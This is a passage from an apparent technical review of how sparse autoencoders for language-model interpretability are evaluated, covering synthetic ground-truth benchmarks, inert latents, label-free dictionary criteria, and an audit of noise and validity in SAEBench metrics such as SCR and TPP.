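The Matryoshka SAEs had two advantages here. Two-thirds of the features belong to trees, the structure that nested training handles best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also gave these SAEs an extra loss term to revive dead latents, which helped most at low L0. Matryoshka SAEs recovered far fewer features than TopK SAEs in the synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, where features occurred independently. The ranking therefore depends on how much hierarchy the data contains, which is unknown for language models.

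Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Every feature in it is a linear direction, as SAEs assume, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. They acknowledge that success is weaker evidence, because real features may not all be linear and may have structure that nobody has thought to simulate. Failure is also somewhat ambiguous, because the benchmark has four times as many features as the SAE has latents. An SAE can then lower its reconstruction error by mixing features, and it might mix them less on a real model if the shortage of latents there is smaller. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the shortage realistic and want methods that work despite it.

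### When a matching latent has no effect

A latent can have the right direction and still play no part when its feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often this happens in a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of the features. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on its activations and counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent had an absolute cosine similarity of 0.90 or more with it.

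A TopK SAE with 4 active latents per input recovered all 22 features. One with 13 active latents recovered only 11 per cent of them, even though its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower.

Bal then ablated the latent matched to each recovered feature and ran the rest of the network. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents (9 per cent) were causally inert. They never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them changed nothing. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 (77 per cent) were inert, including some with a similarity very close to 1.

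One cause is that the small network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. Suppose "hot" has the direction (1, 0) and "cold" has (−1, 0). A latent with direction (1, 0) has a similarity of 1 with "hot" and −1 with "cold", so it matches both perfectly if we ignore the sign. But on a cold input, ReLU sets the encoder's negative result to zero. Ablating the latent then has no effect, although forcing it to a negative value would add "cold" to the activation. Bal found five pairs of this kind, in which a latent that was useless for detecting a feature could still steer it selectively.

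The other cause occurs in degraded TopK SAEs, where other latents displace the matching latent from the k active ones. This is an encoder failure, so comparing decoder directions can't reveal it.

These percentages are weak evidence of how common inert latents are in practice. They come from one independent researcher's manuscript, with public code, and the 77 per cent describes a deliberately poor SAE on a toy network. Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 concepts. Only 7 concepts had a latent above the similarity threshold, and 1 of those 7 latents was inert. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to above 50 per cent.

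GT-MCC also ignores the sign of the similarity, but opposite pairs are not a concern in SynthSAEBench because its features overlap only slightly. GT-F1 would detect both kinds of inert latent because it is computed from when each latent fires.

### Scoring the whole dictionary without labels

For language models, the alternative is to define what a good dictionary looks like and measure that over all latents or a broad sample. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, start from the use of latents in explanations. An explanation assigns credit for a model's output to individual latents, so each latent should be an "atomic interpretable unit" that needs no further breaking down. Ideally, latents and concepts correspond one to one, and only a few latents are active at a time. Zhang and Wang derive five criteria from this:

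| Criterion | What it requires | How Zhang and Wang measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | No two latents represent the same concept | Pairs of decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 |
| Completeness | Every concept has a latent | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | Each latent represents one concept | A ranking test with a language model |
| No dead units | Every latent fires on some inputs | How often each latent fires |
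| Sparsity | Few latents fire on each input | L0 |

"Completeness" here means that no concept is missing, whereas in SAEBench it means that a small set of latents captures all of one concept. Monosemanticity corresponds to isolation applied to single latents. These criteria are stricter than the definition of disentanglement used so far, which allows a small group of latents to represent a concept.

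The measure of completeness is weak, because an SAE that has absorbed "mammal" into "pig" can have no reconstruction error at all. The ranking test is the main new contribution. Zhang and Wang call it DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation), where a latent's dominance is its share of the total activation:

dominance of latent i = |hᵢ| / Σ |hⱼ|, averaged over inputs.

If three latents fire with values 6, 3 and 1, their dominance on that input is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The test has four steps:

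1. Sort the latents by dominance, divide them into four equal groups, and sample 20 from each group.
2. Give a language model the 20 texts that activate a latent most, and have it describe the latent in at most 15 words.
3. Choose three other texts, on which the latent's activation is high, medium and low, and ask the model to rank them using only the description.
4. Repeat this for 20 sets of texts and record how often the whole order is right. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

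The medium texts can reveal that a latent has a second meaning. Suppose a latent fires strongly on French and weakly on chemistry, but its description mentions only French. A test of whether the latent fires on random texts would rarely include chemistry, so the description would look accurate. In DAME, the medium text may be about chemistry, and a model relying on the description would have no reason to rank it above the low text.

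Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. The model ranked the texts correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 per cent for the rest. The gap was largest for BatchTopK SAEs (5.9 percentage points) and TopK SAEs (5.1), and absent for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs. About 65 per cent of SAEs scored lower on their dominant latents. The average gap persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer descriptions, compared latents that fire equally often, and used a different language model.

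They conclude that the latents that contribute most to the model's computation are the least interpretable. But the difference, though real, is small, and dominance measures how large a latent's value is, not how much the model's output depends on it. DAME is also only indirect evidence about mixing, because a latent for a single concept can score badly if a short description doesn't explain why it fires more strongly on some texts than on others.

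In a further experiment without a language model, Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on synthetic data with 128 known concepts. They measured how much more closely each latent tracked its best-matching concept than its second-best. In 71 of the SAEs, this margin was significantly smaller for dominant latents, which supports the claim that these latents mix concepts more.

### Several latents with one direction

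Dominant latents also have more near-duplicates, meaning other latents with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. For the median SAE, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many as the average active latent. Many of these near-duplicates have quite different encoder patterns, so they can add nearly the same direction to the activation in different contexts. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. For example, an SAE might have one latent for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour in descriptions of cars, but none for colour in general.

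Zhang and Wang give the example of two latents in a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one for "the" and one for possessives such as "its" and "whose". The latents' decoder directions have a similarity of 0.74. In a sample of text, the latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations changed its predictions in almost the same way.

This shows the two latents have similar effects, but they may still represent distinct concepts. "The" and "its" both introduce a noun, so even completely separate latents for them would push the model towards similar predictions. Zhang and Wang found that latents with similar directions tend to have similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42 over 95,206 pairs. High similarity is therefore some evidence that two latents duplicate each other, but it doesn't show that either one mixes concepts.

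The criteria were also poor predictors of the labelled tests, even though an SAE whose latents are distinct and easy to describe should do well on TPP and RAVEL. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, a combined rank on these two properties had a correlation of 0.23 with TPP and −0.19 with RAVEL, the latter not significant. Loss recovered alone had correlations of 0.71 with TPP and 0.96 with RAVEL. Loss recovered, TPP and RAVEL all tend to rise with L0, which may explain much of these higher correlations, but the result adds to the evidence that RAVEL depends heavily on reconstruction.

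### Decoder orthogonality

Decoder orthogonality is a simpler label-free score. It is the average cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, and values near zero are supposed to show that latents represent separate concepts. Shin and Kim (2026) use it to measure disentanglement in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a TopK SAE with 12,288 latents on 1,024-dimensional sentence embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.0408, which they take as confirmation that the learned directions are independent.

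Random directions would score better, since their average cosine similarity in 1,024 dimensions is about 0.025 if we ignore signs and zero if we don't. Shin and Kim's SAE also has a latent that fires on the football club Ajax, a ship named Ajax and the Greek hero, and its direction can be nearly perpendicular to all the others even though it stands for three things.

The average also hides duplicates. An SAE with 12,288 latents has about 75 million pairs. If every latent had one exact copy, the 6,144 identical pairs would raise the average by less than 0.0001. Each latent's similarity to its nearest latent, which Bussmann and colleagues used, would reveal the copies.

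Even a better average would give the wrong dictionary a better score when true features overlap. In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, five features share two dimensions, and the average similarity between them is 0.56 if we ignore signs. An SAE that recovered all five would get that score, while an SAE with just two perpendicular latents would score zero and miss at least three features. Bal's opposite pairs are a more extreme case, because a correct SAE needs two latents that point in opposite directions, which gives them a similarity of 1 if we ignore signs. Related concepts in a language model may also overlap. Low overlap is a reasonable goal only to the extent that the model's own features are close to perpendicular.

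### Agreement between training runs

Researchers can also compare two SAEs trained on the same model from different random weights. If the model has one set of true features and training reliably finds it, both SAEs should learn the same latents. Zhang and Wang cite an experiment by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in which runs shared only 30 per cent of their features.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) examined whether SAEs with similar benchmark scores have the same latents. They varied the amount of training data instead of the starting weights, and compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder pattern and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities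 exceeded 0.7.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The benchmark scores are for SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 80. Ghosh and colleagues do not give the width or L0 for the last two rows.

| Training tokens | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million | 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| SCR (N = 20) | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
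| TPP (N = 20) | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Sparse probing (one latent) | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Latents with the same partner by both methods | 67% | 80% | 83% | |
| Shared latents | 2% | 17% | 29% | |

SCR was nearly the same with 5 million tokens as with 500 million, although very few latents met the strict criterion. Two-thirds of the latents had a consistent partner, but the partners were often only loosely related. In one moderately similar pair from a ReLU SAE, the latent in the smaller run responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Similar benchmark scores therefore don't show that two SAEs have found the same concepts.

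Some scores got worse with more training data. In a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 160, SCR fell from 0.337 to 0.202 as the training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Absorption also increased with training data in ReLU SAEs.

The percentages of shared latents also lack a baseline, because Ghosh and colleagues don't report how many latents two SAEs share when both train on 500 million tokens from different starting weights. If that figure were about 30 per cent, the SAEs trained on 50 million tokens would already agree with the reference as well as could be expected. Their runs may also have had the same starting weights. In two of their three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. Runs with different starting weights might agree less.

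### Does instability imply entanglement?

Two SAEs can learn different latents even if neither mixes concepts. Suppose a model has 8,192 equally useful features and each SAE learns a random 4,096 of them perfectly, one per latent. On average, the two SAEs would share only half their latents. Two SAEs may also differ only in feature splitting. For example, one may have separate latents for capital and lower-case L, while the other has a single latent for both.

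Agreement between SAEs also doesn't show that concepts are separate. The sparsity penalty favours absorption in every run, so two SAEs can both learn the features "mammal except pig" and "pig with mammal" and agree perfectly.

Instability is better evidence of mixing when two SAEs cover the same space with different directions. If one has latents for "French" and "chemistry" and the other has latents for their sum and difference, both can represent the same activations, but only the first separates the concepts. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gerasimov and others (2026) found something like this in real SAEs. Latents that changed between runs clustered in small subspaces that recurred across runs, which suggests that training recovers these subspaces reliably but the directions within them are arbitrary. If the model uses particular directions there, at least one of the SAEs must be mixing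 them. But the unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, so the model may not have definite features in those subspaces.

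## How reliable are the benchmark scores?

A single SAE can get different scores from the same benchmark. SCR, TPP and sparse probing all sample texts and train probes on them, so each result depends partly on a random seed. Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different latents. A score difference between two SAEs means little if it is no larger than the difference between two runs of the benchmark on one SAE.

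Chanin measured this noise in his May 2026 audit of SAEBench. He co-wrote SAEBench and helped implement its absorption metric. He also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, the synthetic data set that supplies the known features for part of the audit.

Chanin's audit covers six evaluations: both versions of sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and automated interpretability. It leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which he regards as a diagnosis of one fault rather than a measure of overall quality. He checked whether each score stays the same when the same SAE is scored again, whether it improves during training, whether it distinguishes between different SAEs, and whether it agrees with known features. He advised against further use of SCR and TPP.

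### Scoring one SAE five times

To test for noise, Chanin ran every evaluation with five different seeds on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and sits at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Any variation in the scores therefore came from the metric.

He then worked out how large a difference between two SAEs has to be before it is unlikely to be noise. If a score has a standard deviation of s from one seed to the next, the difference between two SAEs scored once each has a standard deviation of √2 × s. With s known exactly, a difference would need to exceed 1.96 of these to be significant at the 95 per cent level. Five runs give only a rough estimate of s, which raises the multiplier to 2.78 (from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom):

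smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

Applying this to the main scores gives:

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
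| RAVEL, disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, N = 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

Karvonen and colleagues use N = 20 in their main comparisons. At that setting, two SAEs have to differ by about 0.03 on SCR, or about 0.06 on TPP, for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. This SAE's mean TPP is only 0.045, so another SAE could score twice as high and the difference might still be noise.

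RAVEL's disentanglement score varies by only 0.001 between seeds, while the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, each vary by almost 0.02. When one of them rises, the other must therefore fall by nearly the same amount. Perhaps the trained mask copies more latents on some seeds, which changes the target attribute more often but also disturbs the others. A difference in cause scores alone has to be much larger than a difference in the average to stand out from the variation between seeds.

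Chanin repeated the test on three other public SAEs. At N = 20 the results were:

| SAE | SCR, mean | SCR, smallest reliable difference | TPP, mean | TPP, smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.263 | 0.031 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.363 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.181 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.016 |

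He says that the noise varies up to about twofold between SAEs. For TPP at N = 20, however, the standard deviation ranges from 0.001 on GPT-2 small to 0.021 on the narrower Gemma SAE. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since each estimate comes from five runs. Even so, a threshold from one SAE is only a rough guide for another, and anyone who needs a precise threshold has to rescore their own SAE.

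Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. For S runs per SAE, Chanin gives the formula

smallest reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S),

where t is the 95 per cent cut-off with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. With three runs, t is 2.78 and the threshold is about 2.3s. With five, t is 2.31 and the threshold is about 1.5s. He states smaller multipliers, 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from his formula. The 1.6 would be correct for three runs if s were known exactly, but five runs would need 1.24 even then. By the formula, five runs per SAE reduce the threshold at N = 20 to about 0.012 for SCR and 0.023 for TPP, which is still half of this SAE's TPP score.

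The formula assumes that the noise in the two scores is independent. If researchers score both SAEs with the same seed, the SAEs may share texts and probes, and part of the noise would cancel when the scores are subtracted. A smaller difference could then be reliable, but only for those texts and probes until someone repeats the comparison with others.

These thresholds also cover only the noise in scoring. Comparing two designs requires accounting for randomness in training as well, because two SAEs of the same design can turn out differently.

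### Scores during training

To see how scores change as an SAE learns, Chanin trained four SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with one of each type at an L0 of 50 and one at 100. Each trained on 1.5 billion tokens, and he scored 28 snapshots of each. He then fitted a straight line to the scores after the first 100 million tokens. The table gives the slopes, in score per billion tokens:

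| | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, BatchTopK, L0 50 | +0.039 | +0.057 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.046 | −0.030 |
| TPP, BatchTopK, L0 100 | +0.016 | +0.048 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.056 | −0.062 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, L0 50 | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| TPP, Matryoshka, L0 100 | +0.019 | +0.054 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.029 | −0.046 |
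| SCR, BatchTopK, L0 50 | −0.040 | −0.028 | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.083 | −0.038 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, L0 100 | −0.019 | −0.030 | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.103 | −0.060 |

TPP rose for all four SAEs at N = 10 and fell for all four at N = 50 and above. SCR fell at every N for both BatchTopK SAEs. For the Matryoshka SAEs, SCR fell at N = 50 and above but not at N = 10.

The drops are large enough to matter. At N = 10, SCR in the sparser BatchTopK SAE fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the remaining 1.4 billion, which is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference for the Gemma Scope SAE at that setting.

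An SAE's score on a good disentanglement metric could fall during training, although Chanin treats a falling score as a clear sign of a bad metric because it implies that training makes the SAE worse. Training reduces reconstruction error under a sparsity constraint, which can reward absorption and splitting, so an SAE could become better at reconstruction and worse at separating concepts. The SCR results at N = 10 fit this explanation, because the score fell for the BatchTopK SAEs but not for the Matryoshka SAEs, whose training discourages absorption. Ghosh and colleagues also found more absorption in ReLU SAEs trained on more data.

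The slopes start after 100 million tokens, and an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics at N = 10, so the falling scores don't show that an untrained SAE would score best. The training test gives some reason to suspect SCR at small N, but it can't establish whether the metric or the SAE is getting worse.

The four SAEs also show how well each metric separates designs that differ a lot. Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation of one SAE's score around its own trend:

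| Metric | Spread between SAEs ÷ fluctuation |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 |
| SCR, N = 2 to 20 | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| TPP, N = 50 and 100 | 3.0 to 3.9 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| SCR, N = 50 and above | 1.5 |
| TPP, N = 5, 10 and 500 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| RAVEL, cause and isolation | 1.0 and 0.7 |

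At small N, SCR separated these SAEs better than RAVEL or automated interpretability did, although Chanin recommends keeping both of those. A high ratio doesn't show that a metric ranks the SAEs correctly. Reconstruction measures have the highest ratios, but they can favour SAEs that mix concepts.

### Twelve Matryoshka SAEs

Developers more often compare small changes to one design. Chanin imitated this with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries (one to four) he drew at random for each training step. He trained each variant from three random seeds, and each of the twelve resulting SAEs was trained on 300 million tokens.

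He then divided the variance of each score into differences between variants, differences between training runs of the same variant, and changes between snapshots of one run. A metric that can guide design should have a large share in the first column:

| Metric | Variants | Training runs | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
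| RAVEL, disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, N = 20 | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| TPP, N = 20 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with no real differences, the share attributed to variants exceeded 20 per cent less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20 per cent: four basic measures such as explained variance, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

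For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, each of the three training seeds produced a different best variant, so a researcher who trained each variant only once would have picked a winner that depended on the seed. Chanin notes that three random picks from four variants would all differ 38 per cent of the time, so these disagreements illustrate the problem but add no independent evidence of it.

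The variants may have scored too similarly to tell apart because the metrics are too noisy, or because the number of nested dictionaries makes no difference to how well an SAE separates concepts. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because no independent measure of disentanglement is available for these SAEs.

The other columns are easier to interpret. For TPP at N = 20, 80 per cent of the variance came from changes between snapshots of the same run, so a single score is weak evidence even about one SAE. SCR at N = 20 was fairly steady within a run but differed between runs of the same variant. Some runs may have separated gender and profession better than others, or happened to suit the few class pairs in the test. Either way, comparing two designs on SCR requires several training runs of each, and rescoring the same SAE won't help.

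The metrics' rankings also differed more when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between metrics was +0.44 for the four SAEs in the first experiment and +0.08 for the Matryoshka variants. For those variants, sparse probing with one latent and sparse probing with ten had a rank correlation of −0.4, so their rankings were partly reversed.

### Agreement with known features

A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin compared the metrics with the ground-truth scores GT-MCC and GT-F1 on SynthSAEBench. He used 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, covering five types at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. He could not include RAVEL or automated interpretability because they need a real language model or real text.

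He built synthetic versions of the remaining tasks. For sparse probing, a label is either one feature or a combination of two or three, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098", because a human concept may correspond to several features. For TPP, four features with the same parent stand in for four professions. For SCR, two features from different trees stand in for profession and gender.

The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. A value of +1 means the metric and the known-feature score put the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. All the tasks in the table use the 4,096 most frequent features, which the SAEs have enough latents to represent.

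| Metric | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, k = 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features, k = 16 | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, N = 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, N = 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP, N = 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, N = 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, N = 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

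Sparse probing scores agree fairly well with GT-MCC but distinguish poorly between good SAEs and very good ones. Probes using 16 latents classified single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy for almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. SAEBench uses at most five latents, so its scores are probably further below the maximum.

TPP at N = 10 has almost no correlation with GT-MCC and a strong negative correlation with GT-F1. Its correlation with GT-MCC was higher (+0.42) when Chanin built the tasks from rarer features that the SAEs had no room for. He takes this as a sign that TPP responds to mixing between features that have their own latents and features that don't.

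Differences in L0 may explain part of these correlations. As L0 rises, GT-F1 falls for most SAE types, while GT-MCC stays level or rises slightly. A metric that increased with L0 would therefore correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1, as TPP does at N = 100 and 500. TPP also rises with L0 on real models. Correlations among SAEs with the same L0 would be a cleaner test.

SCR agrees moderately with both known-feature scores at N = 10 and disagrees with both at N = 100 and 500. Chanin also scored the perfect SAE he had built by hand from the true features. Of the 35 trained SAEs, 11 got a higher SCR than the perfect one at N = 10.

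The fixed N is a likely explanation. SCR needs to zero only one latent in a perfect SAE, or two where the cue combines two features, but it zeroes ten, and the others may carry information that the classifier needs. An SAE that concentrates each concept in fewer latents loses more unrelated ones at a large N, which could also explain why the correlation turns negative. A perfect SAE can also score lower because the biased probe keeps its old threshold after the ablation. Chanin didn't test either explanation.

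He did check whether the results depended on the synthetic data by training five new SAEs on each of three variants:

| Synthetic data | SAEs | Correlation of SCR (N = 10) with GT-MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35 | +0.65 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 5 | +0.90 |
| Features occur half as often | 5 | +0.30 |
| Features occur 1.5 times as often | 5 | −0.10 |

Chanin says that sampling noise in the tasks can't explain a range from +0.90 to −0.10. But with only five SAEs, a rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.5 when there is no relationship, so values this far apart are not very surprising. He lists as a limitation that the range combines real differences between the data sets with noise from using one set of tasks for each. The variants are therefore weak evidence that the +0.65 doesn't carry over to other data.

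SCR also depends on how the experimenter trains the probes. In a panel that included the perfect SAE and three damaged ones, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC was +0.79 with the standard batch size of 16 and +0.54 with a batch size of 64.

All of this evidence comes from one family of synthetic data, in which every concept is a linear direction. GT-MCC and GT-F1 average over thousands of latents, while SCR used only 9 to 12 pairs of features per run. SCR could measure those pairs correctly and still correlate weakly with the averages.

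### Should researchers drop SCR and TPP?

The evidence that SCR is unreliable is strong at N = 50 and above. At those settings, its scores fell during training for all four SAEs, distinguished poorly between them and correlated negatively with the known features.

At N = 10, SCR agreed with GT-MCC about as well as sparse probing with one latent, and it distinguished between different designs almost as well. But it ranked a perfect SAE below many trained ones, so a higher score doesn't always mean better disentanglement. SCR at small N can support a comparison between very different designs when the gap is large and holds over several training runs, but it is a poor guide for tuning one design.

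The case against TPP is stronger at the settings people use. On Gemma-2-2B, most TPP differences at N = 10 or 20 are too small to distinguish from noise, and at N = 10 the score doesn't track GT-MCC. A larger N helps with both problems, but TPP then falls during training, so no setting passes both the training test and the known-feature test.

TPP did better on the three variants of the synthetic data, with correlations of +0.65 to +0.77. But four of the nine SAEs in each of those panels were either damaged or perfect, so the correlations may only reflect a difference in TPP scores between working and broken SAEs.

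Dropping both metrics would give researchers steadier scores but leave them little to measure isolation with. Chanin recommends reporting reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score, but only the RAVEL score tests whether changing one concept leaves others alone. He could not check it against known features, and earlier results suggest that it depends heavily on reconstruction.

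Chanin suggests improving the metrics by using more datasets and more reliable probes. SCR and TPP use only two datasets each, compared with 113 for sae-probes.

### Which published differences are larger than the noise?

Chanin did not apply his thresholds to the lead that Karvonen and colleagues report for Matryoshka SAEs, but we can do so roughly for SCR, where the lead is 30 to 40 per cent. If the other types score about 0.26, like the wider Gemma Scope SAE, a 30 per cent lead is a difference of about 0.08, well above the threshold of 0.03. A lead of that size would fall below the threshold only if the other types scored below about 0.10.

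Matryoshka SAEs also lead at a range of L0 values. Because these SAEs were trained separately, the lead is less likely to come from one lucky training run. Matryoshka SAEs have the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 on SynthSAEBench too, although the benchmark's data suits them.

Matryoshka's lead on TPP is less certain. If another SAE scores 0.045 at N = 20, a Matryoshka SAE would need to score at least 0.108 for one run of each to show a reliable difference. Karvonen and colleagues give no margin for TPP in their discussion of the results. The largest reported gap on absorption is between BatchTopK at 0.49 and Matryoshka at 0.05. The audit did not measure the absorption metric's noise, so there is no threshold for it, but noise would have to be extreme to produce a gap that large.

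The order of the SAE types that rank between Matryoshka and ReLU is mostly undetermined on SCR and on sparse probing with one latent. Two of these SAEs with SCR scores near 0.26 would have to differ by about 12 per cent for their ranking to be reliable. On sparse probing, where all types score within a narrow range, they would have to differ by 0.035. Seven types also make 21 pairs, so about one pair would pass a 95 per cent threshold by chance even if all seven types were equally good.

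The same thresholds can be set against other results from earlier sections, using the Gemma Scope SAE closest in width:

| Comparison | Difference | Smallest reliable difference | Larger than the noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 16,384 latents, 5 million or 500 million training tokens: SCR, N = 20 | 0.002 | 0.043 | No |
| The same SAEs: RAVEL | 0.018 | 0.012 | Yes |
| BatchTopK, 65,536 latents, 5 million or 500 million training tokens: SCR, N = 20 | 0.135 | 0.031 | Yes |
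| ReLU SAEs with and without whitening: TPP, N = 20 | 0.077 | 0.063 | Yes, narrowly |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 or 65,000 latents: SCR, N = 10 | 0.113 | 0.035 | Yes |
| Gemma Scope, 16,000 or 65,000 latents: TPP, N = 10 | 0.012 | 0.059 | No |

The whitening result averages several SAEs from two models, and the Gemma Scope results average five runs each, so their true thresholds are lower. Even with five runs, the TPP difference between the Gemma Scope SAEs is still within the noise.

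A difference larger than the scoring noise can still come from chance in training. As Ghosh and colleagues increased the training data, the score for sparse probing with one latent rose, fell and rose again, by 0.036 to 0.058 each time. All three changes exceed the threshold of about 0.016 for the narrower Gemma Scope SAE. Because the changes have no consistent direction, differences between individual training runs are a more plausible cause than the amount of data.

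### Reception and later work

The other SAEBench authors do not appear to have published a reply. Karvonen and colleagues had already acknowledged in the SAEBench paper that some metrics are "relatively noisy" because they cover few concepts, but they named SCR and absorption as the ones that show clear differences between SAE types. The audit disputes this for SCR when the SAEs are similar, though its results at small N partly support it when the SAEs are very different.

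Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, cites the audit with approval and says that SCR and TPP fail all three of its tests. This is slightly stronger than Chanin's own statement that they fail "multiple" tests.

Noël found another source of unreliable comparisons between SAEs. To measure what a single latent does, researchers often switch it off at the token where it fires most strongly and record how much the model's predictions change. That token can differ between SAEs, so the comparison reflects differences between tokens as well as between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights so that each latent could be compared across them. For any two of the SAEs, the same latent fired most strongly at the same token only 13.9 per cent of the time.

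When each SAE was measured at tokens chosen separately for it, differences between SAEs on particular latents accounted for 7.6 per cent of the variance in measured effects. Measuring all six SAEs at the same tokens reduced this to about zero. A larger sample of text did not help, because it added more tokens on which the SAEs could differ. SCR and TPP ablate sets of latents, and RAVEL edits a fixed token and scores the model's answer, so this problem does not directly affect them. It does affect causal tests of single latents that might replace these benchmarks.

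Low variation across random seeds doesn't make scores comparable between papers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) varied the procedure for automated interpretability and found that such choices account for most of the variance in its scores. Chanin's five runs kept the procedure fixed, so his standard deviation of 0.004 applies only to scores produced by the same procedure.

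Other researchers still use SCR and TPP. Zhang and Wang include both when they compare their criteria with SAEBench. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) states that a higher SCR score means a better SAE, but the audit's result for the perfect SAE contradicts this.

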